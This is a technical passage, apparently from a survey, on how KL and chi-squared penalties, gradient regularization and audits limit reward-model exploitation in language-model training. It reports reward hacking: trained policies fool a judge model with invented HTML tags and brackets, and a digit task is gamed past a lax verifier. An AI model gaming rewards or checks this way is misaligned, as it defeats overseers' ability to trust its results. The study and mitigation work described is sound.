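The same researchers searched for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. A policy that outputs the best of these sequences 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model but raises average reward by less than 0.03. For that reward model, extreme scores were too rare for a KL-penalized policy to benefit from them.

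### How much reward trained policies actually reach

The comparison so far assumes that training finds the optimal policy for each constraint. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 sampled responses per prompt to estimate the highest possible reward at each KL divergence. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on summarization and 7-billion-parameter models on safety prompts with PPO, GRPO and DPO, and kept the best run from an extensive search over settings. All three methods ended well below the estimated maximum reward at every KL divergence tested, while best-of-N matched it or came close.

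A 7% or 12% reduction in the theoretical limit may therefore matter less than how well the training algorithm works. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, which trains on preference pairs and never uses the reward model that scores it. The estimated limit also leaves out any reward from responses much rarer than one in 10,000. Best-of-N needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt to follow the limit across its full range, which is too many for ordinary use.

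### One rare, excellent response

The opposite extreme is a single response that is far better than all others and has a reference probability of one in a million. A policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of ln(10⁶) ≈ 13.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 999,999, so the KL penalty is about 14β and the chi-squared penalty is about a million β. The bias term in Huang and colleagues' theorem for χPO contains the same factor of a million. The table shows how these penalties depend on the response's reference probability.

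| Reference probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 999 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 999,999 |

Suppose the response's reward is 1 higher than every other response's. Always giving it then beats staying with the reference policy if β is below 0.07 under a KL penalty, or below the response's reference probability under a chi-squared penalty. With a fixed budget instead of a penalty, the quantilizer example's limits on how often the policy can give the response apply, ranging from 38% of the time under KL to 0.01% under a density-ratio cap.

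One of the researchers behind *Catastrophic Goodhart* raised this problem in an online comment on a theorem that uses chi-squared divergence to bound the gap between proxy and true reward. The researcher agreed that chi-squared works where KL fails, but called the bound restrictive in practice. A policy that can never become exponentially more likely than the reference policy to reach any state will probably be useful only if the reference policy is already capable.

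The table supports this. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time can learn to solve it every time with a chi-squared divergence of 9. But if the model solves it only once in a million attempts, any β that protects against reward extrapolation elsewhere will also prevent it from learning to solve the problem every time.

The usual reply is that a fixed dataset cannot show whether such a response is good. Everything said here about the excellent response also applies to the one-in-a-million bad response from the earlier example, and if neither occurs in the data, only the reward model's guess separates them. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) contains a short proof with three actions:

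1. The data contain only the first action, which always pays 0.
2. In one possible world the second action pays 1 and the third pays 0. In another world these payoffs are swapped. Both worlds produce exactly the same data.
3. Any learner gives at least one of the two untried actions a probability of at most one half. In the world where that action pays 1, the learner falls short by at least one half.

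A larger dataset of the same kind does not help. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves lower bounds for learning from comparisons, which show that the data must cover the policy one wants to match.

This reply is convincing only when the rewards of seen responses don't help predict those of unseen ones. In the example with 20 switches, 1,000 records were enough to identify a perfect setting that was just as rare, but a chi-squared penalty would have ruled it out. The reply also fails when the comparisons come from a stronger model that often gives the excellent response. The lower bound for offline preference learning in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) depends on coverage by whichever model produced the labelled responses. When another model produced them, a penalty computed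 from π_ref can rule out behaviour that the data support well.

A KL penalty permits the excellent response, but training still has to find it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* notes that a policy needs on average 1/p attempts to produce a response of probability p, or a million attempts for a single prompt in this case. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* cites a proof by Foster and colleagues that, in the worst case, even a learner that collects new comparisons needs exponentially many samples, because its starting policy may never produce the best action. Training with a KL penalty therefore also depends on a capable reference policy, although chi-squared makes this dependence much stricter.

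### Moving the reference policy

A developer can reach rare responses under a strict constraint by periodically replacing the reference policy with the current policy. If each round can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of 100, three rounds can raise it from one in a million to one, since 100³ = 10⁶. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* recommends these resets because strong regularization makes each round easy to optimize, while the sequence of rounds can still reach the best policy. For several algorithms with simplified policies, the paper proves that the number of samples and training steps needed depends on how often the original model gives optimal responses.

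These results concern the reward that training optimizes, and resetting the reference policy does not make that reward more accurate. After three rounds, the policy is as far from the labelled responses as it would be without a cap. Developers who use resets and want to keep the cap's protection would have to label new responses between rounds.

### Evidence that penalties are too cautious

The cost also shows up in experiments by Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026). *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity* studies simulated robots that learn from logs of several policies of very different skill. A divergence penalty keeps the new policy close to the whole mixture, including its worst members. Their alternative uses different penalty functions for density ratios above and below a threshold, and adjusts the weights during training according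 to how well the learned values agree with the logged actions.

They put this penalty into OptiDICE, an offline method that otherwise uses a chi-squared penalty for ratios above 1 and a KL penalty for ratios below 1. For the walking and running robots, they kept these two functions and changed only the threshold and the weights. The average return rose on 17 of 22 datasets. On one dataset from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it rose from 15.9 to 47.0. In a second pair of algorithms, based on IQL, the flexible version stayed within 5 points of the original on 18 datasets and did better on the other four.

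The results show that the shape of a penalty can greatly affect performance, but they don't show that mixed data are the reason. With OptiDICE on HalfCheetah, the flexible penalty helped most when the logs came from two or four policies, and made performance slightly worse when they came from ten. Wang and colleagues also kept OptiDICE's other settings fixed, so a smaller weight on the original penalty might have produced part of the same gain. No combination of penalty functions was best in every environment.

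Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found that a KL penalty can lower accuracy in training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. They trained a small transformer (101,706 parameters) on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The checker was designed to accept the right answer and one wrong answer per problem. When each of these wrong answers was accepted on only one problem, accuracy reached 0.978 without a KL penalty and 0.821 with a penalty coefficient of 0.3.

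The closed form explains most of this. The KL optimum multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers to a problem by the same factor, so wrong answers make up the same share of accepted answers as before. Without the penalty, training reduced that share from 13% to about 3%. The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on problems where a wrong answer is rejected also makes that answer less likely on the problem where it is accepted. The penalty removed this benefit. It also limits each density ratio to exp(1/0.3) ≈ 28, which limits improvement on problems that the starting model almost never solved.

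A chi-squared penalty would have the same effect on the mix of accepted answers, because the density ratio between its optimal policy and the starting model also depends only on the reward. The experiment does not show that penalties hurt in general. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, unpenalized training sometimes made that answer much more common. In such cases, penalizing divergence from the starting model can help.

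Some developers have dropped the penalty when rules check the answers. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite the training recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models. They also note that the Kimi models keep a penalty for stability. Like the rule-based run mentioned earlier, these choices provide little evidence about rewards fitted to human preferences.

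### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues propose a replacement for the KL penalty that does not hold the policy near any reference. Training maximizes

E[r̂(x, y)] − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where ∇J is the gradient of the average fitted reward with respect to the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely change the reward.

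Their argument for why the reward should be more accurate there has three steps:

1. In a flat region, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different fitted rewards.
2. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, every such pair reveals an error in the fitted reward.
3. The reward model's excess loss on the policy's own responses is therefore at least proportional to the frequency of such pairs, so a policy that avoids them removes one source of error.

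The proof assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, neither of which holds for a language model. In practice, the method computes the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once at slightly shifted ones. This lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in the mathematics runs, which hardly matters because generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

The experiments used Qwen 2.5 models, with the strength of each method tuned separately. The first three rows give win rates against reference responses to general instructions, and the rest give accuracy on school mathematics.

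| Reward | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned from preferences | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned from preferences | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule-based | 0.5 billion | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 56.2 ± 1.0% |
| Rule-based | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
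| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With rule-based rewards, the KL column shows that the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and did not help the larger model. With a language model as judge, the larger model's score fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after training without a penalty, and the KL penalty prevented this drop. Models trained without a penalty learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags.

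Gradient regularization did best in all seven rows. It led most clearly on mathematics with a language-model judge, and by less than 2 points for the two smaller preference-trained models.

A separate experiment on summarization suggests that resets work partly in the same way. Resetting the reference policy raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, i rounds of KL-penalized training with resets have the same optimum as a single round with the coefficient β/i. But lowering β did not match the resets, so training's path must also matter. Ackermann and colleagues observed that the gradient norm and the reward model's error both fell late in each round.

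Gradient regularization has no guarantee comparable to the chi-squared error bound, and the experiments do not compare it with a chi-squared penalty. It also does not address errors that are the same across many similar responses. If a reward model overrates every apologetic answer by the same amount, apologizing is a flat optimum. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could then even encourage exploitation, and that a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring.

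## What the coverage assumptions demand and where they fail

Each guarantee so far depends on conditions that a developer must either meet or assume. The table compares these conditions. The first two rows come from Song and colleagues, who designed HyPO to achieve the second row's guarantee without a separate reward model.

| Method | What the data must cover | Assumption about the reward | Source of the labelled responses | Promise |
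|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Every policy it might choose | Implicit reward accurate on average over the data | π_ref | Small shortfall if no density ratio is large |
| Online RLHF with a KL penalty | Every policy in a KL ball around π_ref | Bounded, accurate on average over the data | π_ref | Small shortfall on the KL-penalized objective |
| KL penalty with a pessimistic reward | The KL-regularized optimum | Bounded, within the reward class | π_ref | Fast learning of the KL-penalized objective |
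| χPO | The comparator | Bradley–Terry, bounded, within reach of the policy class | π_ref | True reward close to the comparator's |
| PEPO | The comparator | Bradley–Terry | Any distribution, even an unknown one | The same, for finite sets of prompts and responses |
| Quantilizer | Nothing | Overlooked harm is never negative, and π_ref rarely causes it | Irrelevant | At most 1/q times the expected harm of π_ref |
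| Best-of-N | The comparator, by its largest density ratio | Bounded, small mean squared error under π_ref | π_ref | Near-optimal true reward at a well-chosen N |
| InferenceTimePessimism | The comparator, by its average density ratio | Bounded, small mean squared error under π_ref | π_ref | Near-optimal true reward at a well-chosen β |
| BSPO | Every token of a response, in its context | Accurate on the support | Any, because the reward data define the support | The best supported policy under the fitted reward |

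### Labelled responses from other models

Most of these theorems assume that the labelled responses came from π_ref, but in the TL;DR and UltraFeedback experiments they came from elsewhere.

Suppose the reference policy gives two kinds of response, A and B, equally often. An older model wrote the labelled responses, and one in 10,000 of them is a B. The true reward is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. The reward model scores A correctly but gives B a 1, so its mean squared error on the data is only 0.0001.

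| Policy | Share of B | KL from π_ref | Chi-squared from π_ref | Coverage coefficient | Reward error | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| KL optimum, β = 0.5 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 5,345 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Half chi-squared optimum, β = 0.5 | 75% | 0.13 | 0.25 | 5,625 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Always A | 0% | 0.69 | 1 | 1.0001 | 0 | 0.50 |

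The reference policy's divergence from itself is zero under every measure, yet the fitted reward overstates its quality by 0.5. Of the policies in the table, only the one furthest from π_ref has an accurate reward. The choice between KL and chi-squared hardly matters here, because both measure distance from π_ref, which is the wrong distribution.

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) studies DPO-like losses that compare each response's probability under the trained policy with its probability under a base policy, while a separate distribution generates the labelled responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the base policy helps determine which policy training aims for, as π_ref does in DPO. Whether training can find that policy depends on how well the labelled data cover it.

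Some methods in the framework, such as SimPO, drop the base policy altogether. On a summarization task, dropping it lowered quality slightly but consistently. So a reference policy can be useful even when closeness to it doesn't indicate how accurate the reward is.

A developer can restore the assumption by having people label responses from π_ref. Fine-tuning π_ref on the existing labelled responses is cheaper, but it helps only to the extent that the tuned model reproduces their distribution. Directly measuring distance from the data is difficult when several unknown models generated the responses, because nobody can then compute μ(y|x). BSPO therefore estimates token probabilities from the data, and PEPO relies on disagreement between models.

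### Ratios that multiply with length

Token probability ratios multiply over a response, as in the 200-token example for χPO. At 500 tokens, a ratio of 1.05 per token makes the whole response about 4 × 10¹⁰ times as likely, but the logarithm of this larger ratio is only 24.4.

No policy can raise the probability of every response, so this example uses a change that a policy could make. At each position, the reference policy is equally likely to use a plain word or a technical one. Training raises the probability of the plain word to 60%, independently at each position.

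| Length in tokens | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient | Maximum density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 9,100 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 2,550 | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 500 | 10.1 | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10³⁹ |

At 500 tokens, the bound on the reward error is √(3.3 × 10⁸), or about 18,000, times the root mean squared error on the data. To guarantee an average error below 0.1, the reward model would need a root mean squared error below 0.0000055. The χPO theorem would require more than 10¹⁰ comparisons to match this policy within 0.1, even ignoring its other constants, while the TL;DR experiment used 93,000.

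A chi-squared penalty strong enough to give protection would also prevent this change of vocabulary. With β = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, the mixed penalty in χPO caps every density ratio at 21, but a typical response from the new policy has a ratio of about 24,000. With a coverage coefficient of at most 21, the policy could raise the share of plain words only to 54%.

Long responses also make chi-squared hard to estimate. The obvious method is to average the density ratios of responses sampled from the new policy. In the 500-token example, about half of the true average comes from responses with at least 346 plain words, which the new policy produces only about once in 80,000 responses. An estimate from 1,000 responses will typically be several times too low, and the sample will not reveal the error. By contrast, a KL estimate from the same 1,000 responses has a standard error of only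 0.14, on a true value of 10.1.

The same products appear when developers train on responses from an older or different policy. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask which policy-gradient updates leave the optimal policy unchanged in that case. Within a broad class, they find only two possibilities:

- Weight each response by its full density ratio. The variance of these weights typically grows exponentially with length.
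- Add a KL penalty and subtract a suitable baseline, such as the average penalized reward for the same prompt. At the KL-regularized optimum, the reward minus β times the log density ratio is the same for every response, so subtracting the average leaves nothing to reinforce.

The KL version's update needs only log ratios, not products of token probabilities, which makes it practical for long responses. Its guarantee requires the data to cover every policy, but Cao and colleagues show that shifting the baseline by a constant acts as pessimism and reduces the requirement to single-policy coverage. Lowering the baseline pushes the policy towards all responses in the data, much like the supervised term in DPO+SFT. The coverage conditions still compare probabilities of whole sequences, so the guarantee still depends on those products.

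### Coverage in the reward model's features

These bounds are loose partly because they allow the reward error to vary arbitrarily from one response to the next. A reward model scores responses using features that many of them share, so its errors on those responses are correlated.

Suppose that in the vocabulary example each plain word adds a fixed amount to the true reward, and the reward model misjudges only that amount. Its error is then proportional to the number of plain words, which averages 250 under the reference policy, with a standard deviation of 11.2, and 300 under the new policy. The new policy's average error, measured from the reference average, is 4.5 times the root mean squared error on the data, not 18,000 times. Agarwal and colleagues define coverage by comparing squared errors under the target policy with those on the data. By that definition the coefficient is about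 21 instead of 330 million, and it grows in proportion to length.

Zhu and colleagues base their guarantee for linear rewards on this kind of feature coverage, so their pessimistic method can select the unseen best action in the four-action example. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also measures coverage by the spread of features, and its coverage coefficient never exceeds the maximum density ratio.

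The improvement depends on knowing the features. If the true reward also depends on whether a response is accurate, and the model has no feature for accuracy, good feature coverage gives no information about that part of the error. Huang and colleagues note that the guarantee by Zhu and colleagues applies only to linear models. They also say that their own proof technique does not seem to allow tighter coefficients that exploit the structure of the reward class, so χPO has to rely on density ratios.

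Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply the idea to neural reward models. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a vector z. Training keeps the information that predicts preferences and discards as much as possible of the rest. With m and Σ as the mean and covariance of these vectors for the supervised fine-tuned model's responses, the penalty increases with the Mahalanobis distance

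√((z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)),

which measures how unusual a response is in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between the features. The penalty leaves the policy free to change its wording as long as z stays in the usual range. Miao and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to pessimism in this feature space. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, they found that responses that exploited the reward model stood out as clear outliers, while normal responses did not.

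They also use the distance to detect exploitation. If the vectors are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution (largely unrelated to chi-squared divergence, despite the name), so each response gets a p-value. They flag responses with a p-value below, for example, 0.01 and use the share flagged to measure the severity of the exploitation.

A large distance shows that a response is unusual, but an unusual response isn't necessarily wrong. In the vocabulary example, with the number of plain words as the only feature, this test would flag about 97% of the new policy's responses, whether or not readers prefer plain words. The test also measures distance from the fine-tuned model's responses rather than from the labelled ones. If another model wrote the labelled responses, the problem with A and B recurs in feature space.

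### Preferences without a single reward

Most guarantees for preference data assume that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that one hidden reward explains them all. Groups of people can easily violate this assumption. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts even odds for every pair.

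Without a reward to maximize, Huang and colleagues aim for a minimax winner, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They prove that covering such a policy is not enough to find it. Their proof uses four responses and two possible worlds:

| Response | Against a, b or c | Against d in world 1 | Against d in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Tie | Tie | Always loses |
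| b | Tie | Always loses | Tie |
| c | Tie | Always wins | Always loses |

Always giving a is a minimax winner in world 1, and always giving b is one in world 2. The reference policy can give a and b half the time each, so both winning policies have a density ratio of only 2. But the reference policy never gives d, and the other responses all tie with one another, so both worlds produce the same data however many comparisons there are.

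Every response can lose to another. In world 1, b loses to d and d loses to c. In world 2, a and c both lose to d. The safest mixture gives b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each, but in either world some opponent still beats it 62.5% of the time.

The data cover the winning policy but not its opponents. Under the Bradley–Terry model, matching a comparator requires knowing only the comparator's reward, and an unseen response with a higher reward does no harm. A minimax winner must perform well against every possible opponent, including unseen ones, so part of the difficulty comes from this more demanding goal.

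Huang and colleagues also give a method that needs a stronger condition. It fits a model of pairwise preferences and then trains by self-play. In each round, a response's reward is its estimated advantage over a response from the current policy, and a χPO-style penalty limits density ratios. The final policy is a uniform mixture of the policies from all rounds. The guarantee requires that some policy close to the data is nearly as good an opponent for the learned policy as any other. This is weaker than covering every policy, but the four-response example violates it, because d can be the strongest opponent and no policy close to the data produces it.

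### Errors that a penalty cannot distinguish from progress

A policy can also get worse while staying close to π_ref and well inside the data. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies this problem for verifiable rewards. The verifier, the program that checks responses, accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, such as code that passes the available tests and fails on other inputs. Training rewards all accepted responses equally.

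Shared parameters let the ratio of accepted errors to correct responses change during training, as in the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues. Write p for the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q for the share of accepted responses that are wrong. For correct responses (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected responses (N), let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability. Without a penalty, the logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to correct responses then changes at the rate

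p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖²].

The term containing q is never negative. It grows as errors become more common, because common errors contribute more to the gradient. The other term is positive if the parameter changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor errors over correct responses. In simulations, accuracy rose throughout when errors started at 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%. The verifier's reward increased in all three cases.

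Moya and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell which case applies from the training record, even though it includes every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient. If the true labels of two accepted responses, one right and one wrong, were swapped, the record would stay the same, and any method that uses only the record would make the same update. An update that makes the wrong response rarer would therefore make the right one rarer if the labels were swapped. So no such method can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct responses.

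Penalties on distance from π_ref fall under this result because they depend only on the current policy and π_ref. Suppose there are two possible responses, the verifier accepts both but only one is correct, and π_ref gives each half the time. Both responses earn the same reward, so only the penalty affects the policy. If the current policy gives the correct response 80% of the time, KL and chi-squared both pull it back towards 50%.

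A KL budget limits how common accepted errors can become, but the limit depends on how common they are under π_ref. With a budget of 0.1, they can rise from 1% to about 8%, or from 30% to about 51%.

A reward model that stays fixed while the policy trains is in a similar position. Its preference labels carry real information about quality, so the argument applies only to errors that those labels leave open. Extra knowledge can also rule out the swapped case. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, for example, assume that the learned and true rewards have a known positive correlation ρ under the reference policy. If we measure gains over π_ref in standard deviations of each reward under π_ref, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

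true gain ≥ (learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) · chi-squared)) / ρ.

With ρ = 0.8 and a gain of 0.9 in learned reward, the gain in true reward is at least 0.375 if the chi-squared divergence is 1. If the divergence is 4, the lower bound is negative, so improvement is not guaranteed. Here a chi-squared penalty helps ensure that a change is an improvement, but ρ must first be measured by checking the true quality of a sample of reference responses.

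### What fresh labels change

Moya and colleagues obtain the missing information from audits, in which somebody determines whether an accepted response is really correct. Their correction has three steps:

1. Estimate the gradient of the probability of accepted errors from the audited responses. If audits cover a random quarter of accepted responses, each error found counts four times, which makes the estimate correct on average.
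2. Remove the part of this gradient that lies along the reward gradient. The correction then leaves the growth of the acceptance rate unchanged at that moment, so any reduction in errors becomes an equal increase in correct responses.
3. Subtract a multiple of what remains from the ordinary update.

If the audits cover all accepted errors and the multiple is large enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards errors, errors become rarer and correct responses more common. This guarantee holds for exact gradients and accurate audits, and systematic mistakes in the audits would undermine it.

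One experiment tested the correction on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when audits covered every accepted response, and 95.2% when they covered a quarter of them. The hint made cheating unusually easy, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary tasks. In a separate simulation with a small neural policy, the gradient regularization discussed earlier did not stop errors from becoming more common.

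Fresh preference labels can also improve coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyzes DPO in rounds, with new comparisons between the current policy's own responses in each round. A large enough batch brings the policy closer to the optimum. The improved policy's responses are more informative about the optimum, so the next batch reduces the error further. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of C · ln(1/ε) comparisons, where C is the largest feature-level coverage coefficient among policies as far from the optimum as the starting policy may be. A fixed dataset from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. For C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 4,600 comparisons with new labels each round and 10 million with the fixed dataset.

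The proof assumes known features, Bradley–Terry preferences and a policy class that contains the optimum. The first batch still needs roughly C comparisons, so a starting model that almost never gives an informative response remains a problem. The paper also describes a method that uses the responses' features to choose which ones to compare, which removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds.

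New labels help only if they carry information that the reward lacks. More verdicts from the same faulty verifier would leave the swapped labels as indistinguishable as before. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also cites evidence that repeated training on one AI annotator's judgements can lead to overfitting.
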